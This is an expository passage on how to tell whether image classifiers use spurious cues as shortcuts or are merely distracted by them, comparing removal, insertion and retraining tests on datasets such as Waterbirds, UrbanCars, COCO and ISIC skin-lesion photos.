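A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 slides small filters across a continuous grid, so it can't skip a region. Balasubramanian and Feizi developed layer masking to approximate skipping one. Before each filter layer, the method clears the masked region and fills a narrow band along its edge with averages of the neighbouring visible values, so that the filters don't react to a sharp border. It then passes a reduced mask to the next layer, where a position counts as visible if any visible input reached it. At the end, it averages only over the visible positions.

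The methods were compared by the area under the curve of ResNet-50's accuracy against the share of the picture removed. A network that was always right would score 1.

| Order of removing 16-by-16 patches | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| Most relevant first | 0.340 | 0.374 | 0.484 |
| Least relevant first | 0.582 | 0.621 | 0.703 |

When removed patches were filled with black or grey, removing random patches did more damage than removing the most relevant ones first. Lost content doesn't explain this, but the shape of the filled area could, because scattered squares look more like a maze than one solid block does. With layer masking, removing the most relevant patches did the most damage, as expected.

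Much of this improvement depends on the band of averaged values. Across all the ways of dividing the pictures and ordering the removals, layer masking scored 0.560, but with zeros in the band instead of averages it scored 0.450, barely more than the 0.440 for grey. The hole shrinks at every layer because any position that receives some visible input becomes visible, so a hole a few pixels wide closes almost immediately. For a very small marker, layer masking is therefore close to filling the hole with the surrounding colours.

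### Cropping also enlarges the object

Cropping out the marker requires no filler, but it usually changes the animal's size and removes everything else near the edges. Most classifiers take pictures of a fixed size, so the experimenter has to enlarge what remains. Cutting a 224-pixel-wide photo down to its central 168 pixels and scaling it back up makes the animal a third wider and gives it 78% more area.

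*ImageNet-Hard* reports a test of ResNet-50 on 324 versions of each ImageNet photo, made by combining 36 sizes with nine positions. With the standard crop, the model classified 75.75% of the photos correctly. For 96.78% of all the photos, at least one of the 324 versions gave the right label. That accuracy isn't achievable in practice, because choosing the right version requires knowing the label. Random guessing with 324 attempts would also reach 32.4%, according to the paper. Even so, many of the errors depended on the framing.

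*ImageNet-Hard* attributes the benefit of zooming in both to isolating the object and to giving the network a higher-resolution view of it. Only the first involves removing a distractor. The effect also depends on the network. On two collections of difficult photos, zooming in on the centre made all the networks trained on ImageNet more accurate, but it made CLIP, which was trained on pictures and captions from the internet, less accurate.

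To separate the effect of removing the marker from the effect of zooming in, one can apply the same crop to unmarked photos with the same mix of dogs and cats. In a hypothetical case where cropping raises accuracy by 8 points on the marked photos and 6 points on the unmarked ones, removing the marker accounts for only about 2 points.

### Scanning a picture patch by patch

When nobody knows which cue to remove, an experimenter can remove each patch in turn. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, published in April 2026, do this by dropping tokens. Let $\hat y$ be the network's confidence in the right class for the complete picture and $\hat y_{-k}$ its confidence without token $k$. The influence of the token is

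$$z_k=\hat y-\hat y_{-k}.$$

A positive influence means the token helped, and its sign is the opposite of the removal effect's. Because the influence is a difference in confidence, it also includes the softmax effect described in the previous section.

They then compare the tokens inside a box that people have drawn around the object, $B_{\text{in}}$, with those outside it, $B_{\text{out}}$. The Average and Maximum Token Spuriosity Indices are

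$$\text{A-TSI}=\frac{\frac{1}{n_{\text{out}}}\sum_{i\in B_{\text{out}}}z_i}{\frac{1}{n_{\text{in}}}\sum_{i\in B_{\text{in}}}z_i},\qquad \text{M-TSI}=\frac{\max_{i\in B_{\text{out}}}z_i}{\max_{i\in B_{\text{in}}}z_i},$$

where $n_{\text{out}}$ and $n_{\text{in}}$ are the numbers of tokens in the two groups. Kang and colleagues interpret a value above 1 as a sign that the network relies on spurious features, and a value between 0 and 1 as a sign that it relies mainly on the object.

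Neither index is suited to finding distractors. Suppose that outside the box, a patch of grass has an influence of +0.20, the marker has −0.20 and everything else has none. The sum in the numerator of A-TSI is $0.20-0.20=0$, the same as if nothing outside the box mattered. If the strongest token inside the box has an influence of +0.10, M-TSI is $0.20/0.10=2$, entirely because of the grass. Without the grass, the largest outside influence and M-TSI would both be 0, even though the marker would still lower the confidence by 20 points.

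A-TSI can also mislead when the averages inside and outside the box are both negative, because their ratio is then positive and looks like an ordinary score. The lowest influence outside the box is the number to check for a distractor, but neither index reports it. Removing one token at a time can miss a cue that covers several patches, because the network may still recognise it from the remaining patches.

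Kang and colleagues applied the indices to the roughly 50,000 photos in ImageNet's validation set, leaving out 11,221 in which the box filled nearly the whole picture. They used three transformers with the same design but different training. The average M-TSI was lower for the 26,317 photos that all three classified correctly than for the 12,458 that at least one got wrong. For the network trained on labels in the usual way, the averages were 0.64 and 0.94. Kang and colleagues report the same pattern for A-TSI, but the averages don't clearly support it, since two of the three networks had a slightly higher A-TSI on the correctly classified photos. This may be partly because helpful and harmful tokens cancel each other out.

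The scan found watermarks that strongly influenced the predictions. But some of the highest scores came from classes such as "ping-pong ball", where the object may fill a single patch and almost everything informative lies outside the box. In some photos of rapeseed, the box covered only a few plants in a field full of them. A high index is therefore a reason to inspect a photo, but doesn't by itself establish a shortcut.

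Nobody has checked the indices against a set of known shortcuts. Kang and colleagues compared them with a test that adds noise inside or outside the object, using 4,375 photos from 20 classes. The indices and the noise test agreed on whether the score was above 1 for 59.5% to 79.5% of the photos, depending on the network and the index. Two unrelated yes-or-no tests that both favor the same answer would agree at least half the time by chance, so 59.5% agreement is weak support for the indices.

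### What retraining measures

Including a mask in training makes it less unusual. In remove-and-retrain (ROAR), an experimenter removes a scoring method's top-ranked features from the training and test pictures, then trains a new network on what is left. If accuracy falls sharply, the removed features were important.

The result describes the remaining data, not the original network. Suppose the dog-and-cat network relies heavily on the red marker. A new network trained without markers can learn to use ears and muzzles and may do just as well. If it does, the animals are recognisable without the marker, which is useful to know before repairing the classifier. But this doesn't show whether the original network used ears and muzzles. Cai and colleagues describe this as a gap between what a model has learned and what the data contain.

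They also identify a problem with the sign of the scores. Suppose a vertical stroke appears in 700 pictures of a 1 and 300 pictures of a 7 (again invented numbers). A picture with the stroke has a 30% chance of being a 7. The stroke gets a positive score in the 1s and a negative score in the 7s, where it counts as evidence for the wrong digit. Removing the highest-scoring features deletes the stroke from the 1s but leaves it in the 7s. Every picture with the stroke is then a 7, so the removal has created a shortcut that the new network can learn.

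Cai and colleagues prove that a feature shared in this way becomes more informative about the class where it remains. This helps explain the retrained network's high accuracy in the digit experiment. One remedy is to rank features by the absolute value of their scores. Another is to keep the highest-scoring features and remove the rest.

They also suggest retraining only the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into logits. This preserves more of the original network than full retraining does and, with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, ran about 100 times faster. The final layer can still learn to weigh the features differently, though, so the retrained network isn't quite the one under investigation. Jain and colleagues found that retraining made little difference for transformers with dropped tokens, so for those it is better to test the original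 network.

### Controls for a removal test

Before attributing the 40 extra correct labels in the running example to the marker, an experimenter should cover regions of the same size elsewhere in the same photos, using the same filler. If that raises accuracy by about as much, the marker is not the cause. The regions should be chosen at random but exclude the animal, since covering a face removes far more information than covering a corner of the lawn.

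A sham edit applies the whole procedure to the same corner of photos that never had a marker. This includes any resizing and saving, which can also change pixels. In the magenta-square experiment from the first section, one could paint a black square in the corner of photos from the two new categories that had no magenta square. A large change in the results would suggest that black itself affects the network. If the edit makes little difference to unmarked photos of both classes, the filler is a less likely explanation for the gain.

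It also helps to repeat the test with a second method that is likely to fail in a different way. Black and grey squares have the same outline, so their agreement adds little evidence. A grey square and a corner copied from another photo make a better pair. If the network is a transformer, so do inpainting and dropping the tokens that cover the marker. If the marker's effect changes sign between methods, at least one of the results reflects a side effect of the edit.

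Because both runs use the same photos, the test for chance should be McNemar's test, which considers only the photos whose result changed. Suppose the net gain of 40 consists of 60 corrected labels and 20 new errors. If the edit had no systematic effect, each of those 80 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 100,000 trials. With 110 corrections and 70 new errors, the net gain would be the same, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4 times in 1,000.

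A patch found by scanning needs to be retested on new photos, because some patches will pass the first test by chance. Suppose an experimenter tests all 196 patches of a 224-by-224-pixel image over a set of photos, and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. Even if no patch has any effect, about $196\times0.05\approx10$ of them will pass. Dividing the threshold by 196, to about 0.026%, keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but may also exclude real but weak cues.

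The alternative is to scan one half of the photos, pick the most suspicious patch, and test only that patch on the other half at the usual 5% level. The second half also gives a fairer estimate of the effect's size. Chance probably helped the patch stand out in the first half, so its effect will tend to be smaller in the second.

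## Comparing images where the cue agrees and disagrees with the label

Even when the controls have ruled out the filler and chance, the 40 extra correct answers in the dog-and-cat example fit both clutter and a shortcut. Suppose that 250 of the 500 marked photos show dogs and 250 show cats. Both of these invented results have 390 correct answers with the marker and 430 without it:

| Role of the marker | Dogs correct, marked | Dogs correct, erased | Cats correct, marked | Cats correct, erased |
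|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter | 195 | 215 | 195 | 215 |
| Shortcut to "dog" | 245 | 205 | 145 | 225 |

Suppose a classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs is tested on photos containing a marker. If the marker is only a distraction, erasing it helps the classifier recognize both animals, but if the marker is a shortcut to "dog", erasing it helps with cats and hurts with dogs. The experimenter should therefore measure the effect of erasing the marker separately on aligned images (marked dogs, if the marker accompanied dogs in training) and conflicting images (marked cats). Counting the markers in the training photos of each class shows which images are aligned. Without those photos, the experimenter can still check whether erasing the marker helps one class and hurts the other.

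### The sign depends on the test mix

Suppose that erasing the marker takes marked dogs from 98% correct to 80% and marked cats from 40% to 85% (invented numbers again). Removal costs 18 points on the dogs and gains 45 on the cats. If a share $d$ of the marked photos show dogs, the overall removal effect in percentage points is

$$-18d+45(1-d)=45-63d.$$

When 90% of the photos show dogs, removing the marker lowers accuracy by 11.7 points. When half do, removing it raises accuracy by 13.5 points. The effect changes sign at $45/63$, or about 71% dogs. The network is the same throughout, so whether an experimenter would call the marker helpful or a distractor depends on the share of dogs in the photos.

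Overall accuracy is an average of the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the test images, which depends on how the photos were collected. A test set sampled like the training data contains mostly aligned images, so it tends to make a shortcut look useful. In the clutter example, erasing the marker raises overall accuracy by 8 points whatever the mix. Changing the mix can turn a gain into a loss only if removing the cue helps one group and hurts the other.

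### Waterbirds and UrbanCars

*Inference Dynamics* measured this trade-off on two artificial datasets. One of them, Waterbirds, consists of cut-out birds pasted onto photos of land or water, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, while the test images have a more even mix.

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts. Each image shows a car pasted onto a city or country background, with another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, to its right. The network has to separate "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" cars, such as trucks. In the training set, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both match in 90.25% of the images and neither matches in 0.25%. The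 test set contains all eight combinations of car type, background and object equally often.

The table shows accuracy before and after editing the images to remove or replace the cue. Worst-group accuracy is the network's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and cues. "Aligned" images are those in which every cue matches the label.

| Dataset | Network | Worst group | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
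| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 74.6% → 84.6% | 98.0% → 92.7% |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 77.0% → 86.8% | 98.2% → 93.3% |
| Waterbirds | Average | 75.8% → 85.7% | 98.1% → 93.0% |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 45.8% → 62.1% | 98.2% → 90.3% |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 49.6% → 65.5% | 98.4% → 91.1% |
| UrbanCars | Average | 47.7% → 63.8% | 98.3% → 90.7% |

After the edit, all four networks were less accurate on aligned images and more accurate in the worst group, which is the pattern of a shortcut. On Waterbirds, the lowest group accuracy rose by an average of 9.9 points, so the group that was worst before the edit gained at least that much on average. If all conflicting images gained 9.9 points and all aligned images lost 5.1, the edit would raise overall accuracy when fewer than 66% of images were aligned and lower it when more were. With the training mix of 95% aligned images, overall accuracy would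 fall by more than 4 points. The other conflicting group probably gained less, which would put the break-even point below 66%.

The size of the gains is less certain than their direction. *Inference Dynamics* describes the main Waterbirds edit as replacing each background with one of the opposite kind. That would turn every aligned image into a conflicting one and vice versa, so the four groups would trade places and the lowest accuracy should stay near 75.8%. The rise to 85.7% fits better with backgrounds drawn at random from both kinds, an alternative that the paper also describes. In either case, some of the aligned images received a misleading background, so the 5.1-point loss probably overstates what the network would lose if the background were absent.

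For UrbanCars, the worst-group figures after removal equal the average of two tests, one for the background and one for the object. Each test removed one cue and grouped the images without regard to the other, which gave four broad groups. The paper defines worst-group accuracy for UrbanCars over eight narrower groups. If the 47.7% before removal uses those eight, part of the 16.1-point rise comes from the change in grouping, because merging the worst group with a better one raises the minimum accuracy.

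### Separating direction from clutter

With two classes, the logits describe the marker's effect more precisely than accuracy does. Let $s$ be the dog logit minus the cat logit. Softmax depends only on this difference, and the network predicts "dog" when $s$ is positive. For each marked photo, the value of $s$ with the marker minus its value without the marker is how far the marker moves the score toward "dog", the class it accompanied in training. Let $a$ be the average shift for the dogs and $c$ the average shift for the cats.

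A cue can do two things to the scores. It can move both classes in the same direction, or it can move them closer together. Two numbers capture this:

$$\text{directional push}=\frac{a+c}{2},\qquad \text{loss of separation}=\frac{c-a}{2}.$$

The distance between the classes is the average of $s$ for dogs minus its average for cats, and the cue changes that distance by $a-c$. The loss is half of the reduction in distance, so $a$ is the push minus the loss, and $c$ is the push plus the loss. Each pair of shifts therefore corresponds to exactly one push and one loss.

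These are not standard measures from the literature, and the values below are invented. To connect the measures to accuracy, suppose that without the cue, $s$ is normally distributed in each class, with a mean of +1 for dogs and −1 for cats and a standard deviation of 1. The network then gets 84.1% of each class right. Suppose also that the cue shifts $s$ by the same amount for every photo in a class.

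| Cue | Shift, dogs | Shift, cats | Push | Loss of separation | Dogs correct | Cats correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut to "dog" | +1.2 | +1.4 | 1.30 | 0.10 | 98.6% | 34.5% |
| Class-neutral distractor | −0.8 | +0.9 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 57.9% | 54.0% |

With equal numbers of dogs and cats, removing either cue raises accuracy, by about 18 points for the shortcut and 28 for the distractor. The push and the loss of separation distinguish the two cues and suggest different repairs. Subtracting 1.3 from $s$ on marked photos would undo almost all of the shortcut's damage, but no constant correction can restore the separation lost to the distractor.

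The distinction is much less clear with labels than with logits. The shortcut raises the share of dogs labelled "dog" by 14.5 points, from 84.1% to 98.6%, and the share of cats labelled "dog" by 49.6 points, from 15.9% to 65.5%. The logits show almost no loss of separation, but half the difference between these two increases is 17.6 points, which looks like a serious loss. The dogs were already close to 100%, so an equal shift in the logits could not change many of their labels. On labels, half the difference is the removal effect for a balanced test set.

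A loss of separation can also be negative, which means that the cue makes the classes easier to tell apart, as a suppressor would. A negative push means that the network uses the cue as evidence against the class the cue accompanied in training.

Bias from the mask can distort the push. If the filler moves every photo 0.5 toward "cat", the shift toward "dog" appears 0.5 too large in both classes, which makes the push 0.5 too high but doesn't affect the loss of separation. The sham edit described earlier estimates this error, which can then be subtracted. Plotting the individual shifts is also useful, because a push near zero may be an average over photos that the marker moves strongly in opposite directions.

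### Where the errors go when there are many classes

With many classes, it also helps to check whether the new errors go mainly to one class or are spread across several, as in the earlier suggestion of adding "bird" as a third class.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues found a shortcut in ImageNet that can be checked this way. Many of its training photos of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, but none of the carton photos in the validation set do. They laid a similar, semi-transparent watermark over every validation photo. ResNet-50's accuracy over all 1,000 classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average probability it gave to "carton" rose by 7.56 points from 0.07%. On the carton photos, where the watermark now agreed with the label, accuracy rose by 40 points.

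If the lost accuracy had become probability spread evenly over the wrong classes, each would have gained about 0.03 points. "Carton" gained 7.56 points, more than 250 times as much, so the watermark pushes the output toward that class. But if the classifier had answered "carton" on every image it newly got wrong, the average probability of "carton" would probably have risen by far more. The watermark also covers the middle of the picture, where the object usually is, and seems to have acted partly as clutter.

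The balance differs between networks. For one version of CLIP, the network trained on pictures and captions, the watermark lowered accuracy by 4.4 points but raised the average probability of "carton" by only 0.01 points. Accuracy on carton photos still rose by 12 points. This suggests that the shortcut is weak and matters mainly when a carton is present, and that most of the lost accuracy comes from something else. Li, Evtimov and colleagues treat the overall fall in accuracy as one measure of reliance on the shortcut, but this seems to overstate the reliance of this network.

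If the classifier exploits the cue as a shortcut, its errors should favour the class that the cue accompanied in training, and an unrelated cue of the same size should favour that class less strongly. Errors concentrated in one class are not sufficient evidence on their own, since black patches also pushed ResNet-50 toward "maze" and a few other classes.

### Congruent, incongruent and cue-free test sets

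An experimenter who can edit the pictures can put the same photos in each group. In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) did this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. They trained networks on each of the 45 possible pairs of classes. In each pair, 30% of the training photos had a three-pixel line in the top-left corner, red for one class and blue for the other.

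The test photos came in three versions. In the congruent version, every photo had a line in the colour paired with its class in training. In the incongruent version, the colours were swapped. The neutral version had no lines. Networks trained in the ordinary way had very high accuracy on the congruent photos and low accuracy on the incongruent ones. The underlying photos were identical, so differences in how hard the animals and vehicles were to recognise can't explain the gap.

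The neutral photos are the baseline. If the cue is a shortcut, accuracy should be highest on congruent photos and lowest on incongruent ones, with neutral photos in between. If it is class-neutral clutter, accuracy should be similar on congruent and incongruent photos, and lower on both than on neutral ones. A network that gets 99% of the neutral photos right can't improve much on congruent ones, so the logits again show more clearly than accuracy whether the cue helps.

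A cue-free picture must also be familiar to the network. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, 70% of the training photos had no line. Dagaev and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour gave away the label, and here the results for a ResNet-56 were more extreme:

| Training digits | Accuracy on coloured digits | Accuracy on ordinary digits |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured | 99.9% | 38.4% |
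| Ordinary | 96.9% | 99.6% |

Colour was a mild distractor for the network trained on ordinary digits, lowering its accuracy by 2.7 points. Removing the colour lowered the accuracy of the network trained on coloured digits by 61.5 points. Most of this loss is probably due to the shortcut, but that network had never seen an ordinary digit, so some of it may come from the pictures looking unfamiliar rather than from the missing clue about the label.

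### Tennis rackets with and without people

Ordinary photos rarely come in such matched versions. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, studied a ResNet-18 that lists the objects in photos from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They divided the photos according to whether they contained a tennis racket and whether they contained a person, and measured how often the network was right about the racket:

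| | Person in the photo | No person |
|---|---|---|
| Racket | 86.6% | 41.2% |
| No racket | 99.5% | 100% |

About 99% of the racket photos in COCO also contain a person, so the aligned images are those with both a racket and a person or with neither. The conflicting images have only one of the two. The network did worse on conflicting images, whether or not they contained a racket, because it was more likely to report a racket when a person was present. This corresponds to a directional push. If people had only been clutter, the network would have missed more rackets when people were present.

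Plumb and colleagues call the 45.4-point difference in the top row the recall gap and the 0.5-point difference in the bottom row the hallucination gap. The hallucination gap is small, but photos with people and no racket are so common that they accounted for roughly 40% of the network's errors about rackets.

Reweighting the group accuracies also gives an estimate of performance on any mix of the groups. The network finds about 86% of the rackets when 99% of the racket photos include people, but it would find about 64% if only half did. These estimates assume that the photos within each group stay similar, which may not be true of photos from another source.

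A network can use a cue even if the cue doesn't often appear with the object. Plumb and colleagues checked about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 in which hiding one object changed the network's answer about the other at least 40% of the time. In one of these pairs, toothbrushes and people, the two objects were almost uncorrelated in the training data. In another, ties and cats, the presence of a cat made the network less likely to report a tie. Conversely, when they built training sets with strong correlations between 13 pairs of objects, the network lost little or no accuracy on a balanced test for five of the pairs. Counting how often a cue and an object appear together in training can therefore help decide which images to call aligned, but it can't show that the network uses the cue.

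### When one group is simply harder

An accuracy gap between groups is not evidence of a shortcut if one group would be harder to classify anyway. Suppose the network gets 90% of marked dogs and 60% of marked cats right, and both figures stay the same after someone erases the marker. If the edit removed the whole marker and changed nothing else, the marker doesn't explain the 30-point gap. The cats may be harder to classify for another reason, such as being photographed at night.

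The same problem affects the tennis rackets. A racket without a player may be half-hidden in a bag or too small to recognise easily. As Plumb and colleagues note, natural groups of photos probably differ in more ways than the one of interest. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) tested for such differences in collections used to compare how models treat photos of men and women. A classifier given only information about colours, objects or backgrounds predicted the gender label with accuracy well above the 50% expected by chance. Objects were the strongest predictor, and predictions from lighting alone were close to chance in three of the collections. A similar classifier, given photos with the marker and the animals hidden, could check whether marked dogs and marked cats have different backgrounds.

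The remedy is to compare the accuracy gap between the classes with and without the cue, using the same photos. In the earlier example, accuracy was 58 points higher on marked dogs than on marked cats (98% against 40%). With the marker removed, it was 5 points lower on dogs (80% against 85%). If the edit was clean, the marker caused the 63-point change, and the remaining 5-point gap reflects that the dog photos were harder to classify.

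Plumb and colleagues covered the people in photos of rackets with grey boxes, leaving the rackets visible, and the network changed its answer 63% of the time. If these were the same photos on which it had found 86.6% of the rackets, most of the changes must have been rackets it no longer found, because it had missed only 13.4% before. Its accuracy after the edit would then be between about 24% and 50%, a range that includes its 41.2% accuracy on natural photos without people. Together, the two results strongly suggest that the network relies on people to detect rackets, although the large grey boxes may have caused some of the changes.

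### When conflicting images are scarce

The stronger the correlation between the cue and the label, the fewer conflicting images there are to test. In UrbanCars, only about 20 of the 8,000 training images have both a background and an object that disagree with the car's label. If a test set had the same proportions, accuracy on this kind of image would depend on very few examples.

Plumb and colleagues searched the web for more photos until each group had at least 30. Thirty photos are enough to detect a large effect but not to measure it precisely. If a network gets 12 of 30 marked cats right, its true accuracy on marked cats could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 58%. Web photos may differ from the original collection in style or quality, so it is safer to add web photos to the aligned groups too.

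Logits are more informative than predicted labels when the group is small, because every photo contributes a shift even if its predicted label stays the same. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 1, 30 photos determine their average to within about 0.4 either way, which is precise enough to detect the shifts of +1.4 and +0.9 in the earlier example. But 30 similar photos are still not representative, and 30 frames from one video of a marked cat are closer to a single observation.

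The experimenter shouldn't also use the conflicting images to choose the mask, the threshold or the network. Delzer and Bender deliberately kept the spurious correlation in their validation data, as happens in practice, and found that the small number of conflicting images made choosing between models unreliable. The choice that scores best may do so by luck. If there are too few conflicting images to split, the experimenter should make every choice using other photos before looking at the conflicting ones.

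Aligned images offer some evidence even without conflicting ones. For marked dogs, the shift toward "dog" is the push minus the loss of separation. If the shift is clearly positive, as in the shortcut example, the marker can't be pure clutter. If it is negative, the marker is harming recognition of the dogs, but there could still be a push smaller than the loss of separation.

The other option is to create the missing images by adding the cue to photos of the other class, as Plumb and colleagues did when too few malignant skin lesions had a coloured sticker beside them. Each original and its edited version form a counterfactual pair, so differences in difficulty between photos don't affect the comparison. However, the pasted cue has to look enough like the real one for the network to respond to it the same way.

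## Inserting, swapping and isolating the cue

An experimenter can erase the red marker only from photos that already have it. Pasting the marker onto unmarked photos shows whether it can cause an error on a photo the network had classified correctly. Swapping it for another mark shows whether its colour and shape matter, or only the presence of something in the corner. Showing the marker without an animal tests whether it alone is enough to produce a label.

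A shortcut to "dog" and a class-neutral distractor predict different results:

| Test | Shortcut to "dog" | Class-neutral distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Insert the marker into unmarked cats | Output moves toward "dog" | Output becomes less certain |
| Insert the marker into unmarked dogs | Output moves toward "dog" | Output becomes less certain |
| Swap it for a blue marker of the same size | Effect shrinks or changes class | Effect stays about the same |
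| Show it on a plain canvas | Output moves toward "dog" | No class gains consistently |

To tell whether the marker is a distraction or a shortcut, the experimenter has to insert it into images of both cats and dogs and compare the shifts in the logits, which gives the directional push described earlier. Inserting it into cat images alone isn't enough, because either kind of cue could make the classifier label a cat "dog".

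The cue-only test needs a baseline because a network assigns a label even to a blank picture. If it labels a grey canvas "dog", then the label "dog" for a marker on that canvas is not evidence that the network links the marker to dogs. The test should instead measure how far the logits move when the marker is added, averaged over several different canvases.

### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

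Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, tested a shortcut already present in the data. They used 21,804 photos of skin lesions from the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). An oval coloured patch appears near the edge of 8,973 of the 19,298 benign photos (46%) and of none of the 2,506 malignant ones. Among photos without a patch, 20% are malignant, compared with 11% of the whole collection.

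Nauta and colleagues say the patches are colour calibration charts but don't explain why only benign lesions have them. Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, attribute the patches to one earlier study, which suggests that their link to benign lesions is an accident of how the archive grew. If that study photographed only harmless moles, all its images with patches would have entered the archive labelled "benign".

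Nauta and colleagues started from VGG16, an older convolutional network pretrained on everyday photos, and trained only its final layers on the lesions. They classified a lesion as malignant if the network gave that class a probability of at least 40%.

They first tested removal by using a generative model to paint skin over the patches in the benign test photos. They widened the available outlines of the patches because these sometimes missed the rim, which could have led the model to repaint the patch. The network correctly classified 99.9% of these photos as benign before the removal and 78.8% after it. The predicted probability of "malignant" rose in nearly all of the photos.

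For the insertion test, they cut patches out of benign photos and pasted them into malignant ones. They discarded photos where the patch landed on the lesion, which left 361 of the 492. The network detected 88.6% of the malignant lesions without a patch and 19.1% with one. This loss of 69.5 percentage points was more than three times the 21.1-point loss in the removal test, and it was more dangerous because a missed cancer can go untreated.

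A pasted patch also hides some skin. To check whether that mattered, Nauta and colleagues painted artificial skin over the same areas instead of inserting patches. The large drops in probability disappeared, so the patches themselves had caused them.

Nauta and colleagues then removed the patches from the training photos by the same inpainting method and trained the network again. The new network had never seen a patch, yet inserting one still lowered its detection rate from 83.9% to 51.2%. They suggest that the rate fell because the patches were unfamiliar. For this network, the patch was a distractor on malignant lesions but not a learned shortcut.

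If an unfamiliar patch causes a drop of about 33 points, the learned association may account for only the other 37 of the 69.5 points lost in the first result. This is a rough estimate, because the two networks may not react to unfamiliar objects in the same way. Inserting patches into benign photos that had none would show whether the retrained network shifts toward "benign" on every lesion or just becomes less certain.

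### The figure of 68%

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, write that a skin-cancer network missed 68% of malignant cases when the patch was absent. They cite Nauta and colleagues, whose paper gives a slightly different number for the opposite condition. In that paper, inserting a patch changed the prediction from "malignant" to "benign" for 69.5% of the 361 malignant lesions, raising the share the network missed from 11.4% to 80.9%.

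The text of the original paper mistakenly describes the 69.5% as a share of the lesions that the network initially classified correctly. That share would be about 78%.

Le and colleagues also inserted patches into malignant photos in their own experiments. The table compares their results for a ResNet-18 with those for VGG16 and for a smaller convolutional network trained by Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*. It shows the share of each group that each network classified correctly.

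| Network | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (Nauta and colleagues) | 53.7% | 99.9% | 88.6% | 19.1% |
| VGG16, retrained without patches | 58.6% | 99.9% | 83.9% | 51.2% |
| ResNet-18 (Le and colleagues) | 92% | 99% | 57% | 37% |
| Small network (Heo and colleagues) | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% | not tested |

The networks differ in their balance of false alarms and missed cancers. Without the patch, VGG16 classifies almost half of the benign lesions as malignant, while the ResNet-18 misses 43% of the malignant ones. With the patch, the ResNet-18 misses 63%, so the patch accounts for 20 percentage points, and attributing all 63% to a shortcut would overstate its effect about threefold.

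Le and colleagues also searched the ResNet-18 for connections it didn't need when the data contained no patched benign photos, and switched them off. An inserted patch then lowered accuracy on malignant lesions by about 4 points instead of 20. But accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to 49%, so some of the connections that responded to patches apparently also helped the network recognise the disease.

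### Benign photos with patches may be easy anyway

VGG16 correctly classified about 99.9% of the benign photos with a patch and 53.7% of those without. Heo and colleagues take the low accuracy on unpatched benign photos as confirmation that a standard network depends on the patch, but the patch may not account for the whole 46-point gap.

The removal test shows that the patch explains less than half of the accuracy gap between benign photos with and without one. After Nauta and colleagues painted over the patches, VGG16 still got 78.8% of those photos right, 25 points more than for benign photos that never had a patch. The retrained network got 99.3% of the painted-over photos right, compared with 58.6% of those that never had a patch.

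Both groups suspect that something other than the patch makes the patched photos easier to classify. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the lesions in them may be more clearly benign. Heo and colleagues point out that these photos consistently show the lesion at a smaller scale. They also tried seven training methods meant to stop a network from using the patch. With all seven, accuracy on patched benign photos stayed between 97.8% and 99.6%, while accuracy on unpatched benign ones reached only 62% to 72%. The networks also missed more cancers than before, which weakens this evidence, because they may just have become more likely to label photos benign.

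Traces of the inpainting might also explain the retrained network's 99.3%. Only benign training photos contained painted-over patches, so the network could have learned to recognise the inpainting instead. Nauta and colleagues checked this by painting over random areas in photos without patches. The retrained network's detection rate for malignant lesions fell from 86.8% to 79.3%, and the original network's from 90.2% to 87.0%. Some of the painted areas covered part of a lesion, which explains some of the loss. The retrained network may have learned a slight association between inpainting and "benign", but one too weak to produce a 41-point gap.

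This also explains why removing the patch revealed much less than inserting it. An easy benign photo is still easy to classify without its patch, so the predicted label often stays the same even if the network had been relying on the patch. When a patch is inserted into a malignant photo, the patch and the lesion support different labels.

### Adding the patch gradually

An insertion test usually compares two pictures, one with the cue and one without. Penzel and Denzler instead blended patches into melanoma photos little by little and recorded the output at each step. They summarise the result as the average size of the change per step,

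$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\left|\nabla_x F(I_x)\right|,$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of steps, $I_x$ is the photo with the patch at strength $x$, and $F$ is the network's output. A score of 0.01 means that the output moves by an average of one percentage point per step.

The experiment used ten melanoma photos that the networks classified correctly, with five different patches for each. Each of four network designs came in three versions. One was trained on lesion photos in which half the harmless moles had patches, another on lesion photos without patches, and the third only on ImageNet's everyday photos.

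| Network | Patches on half the moles | No patches | ImageNet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.00531 | 0.00061 | 0.00062 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.00495 | 0.00018 | 0.00066 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.00519 | 0.00001 | 0.00081 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.00208 | 0.00016 | 0.00129 |

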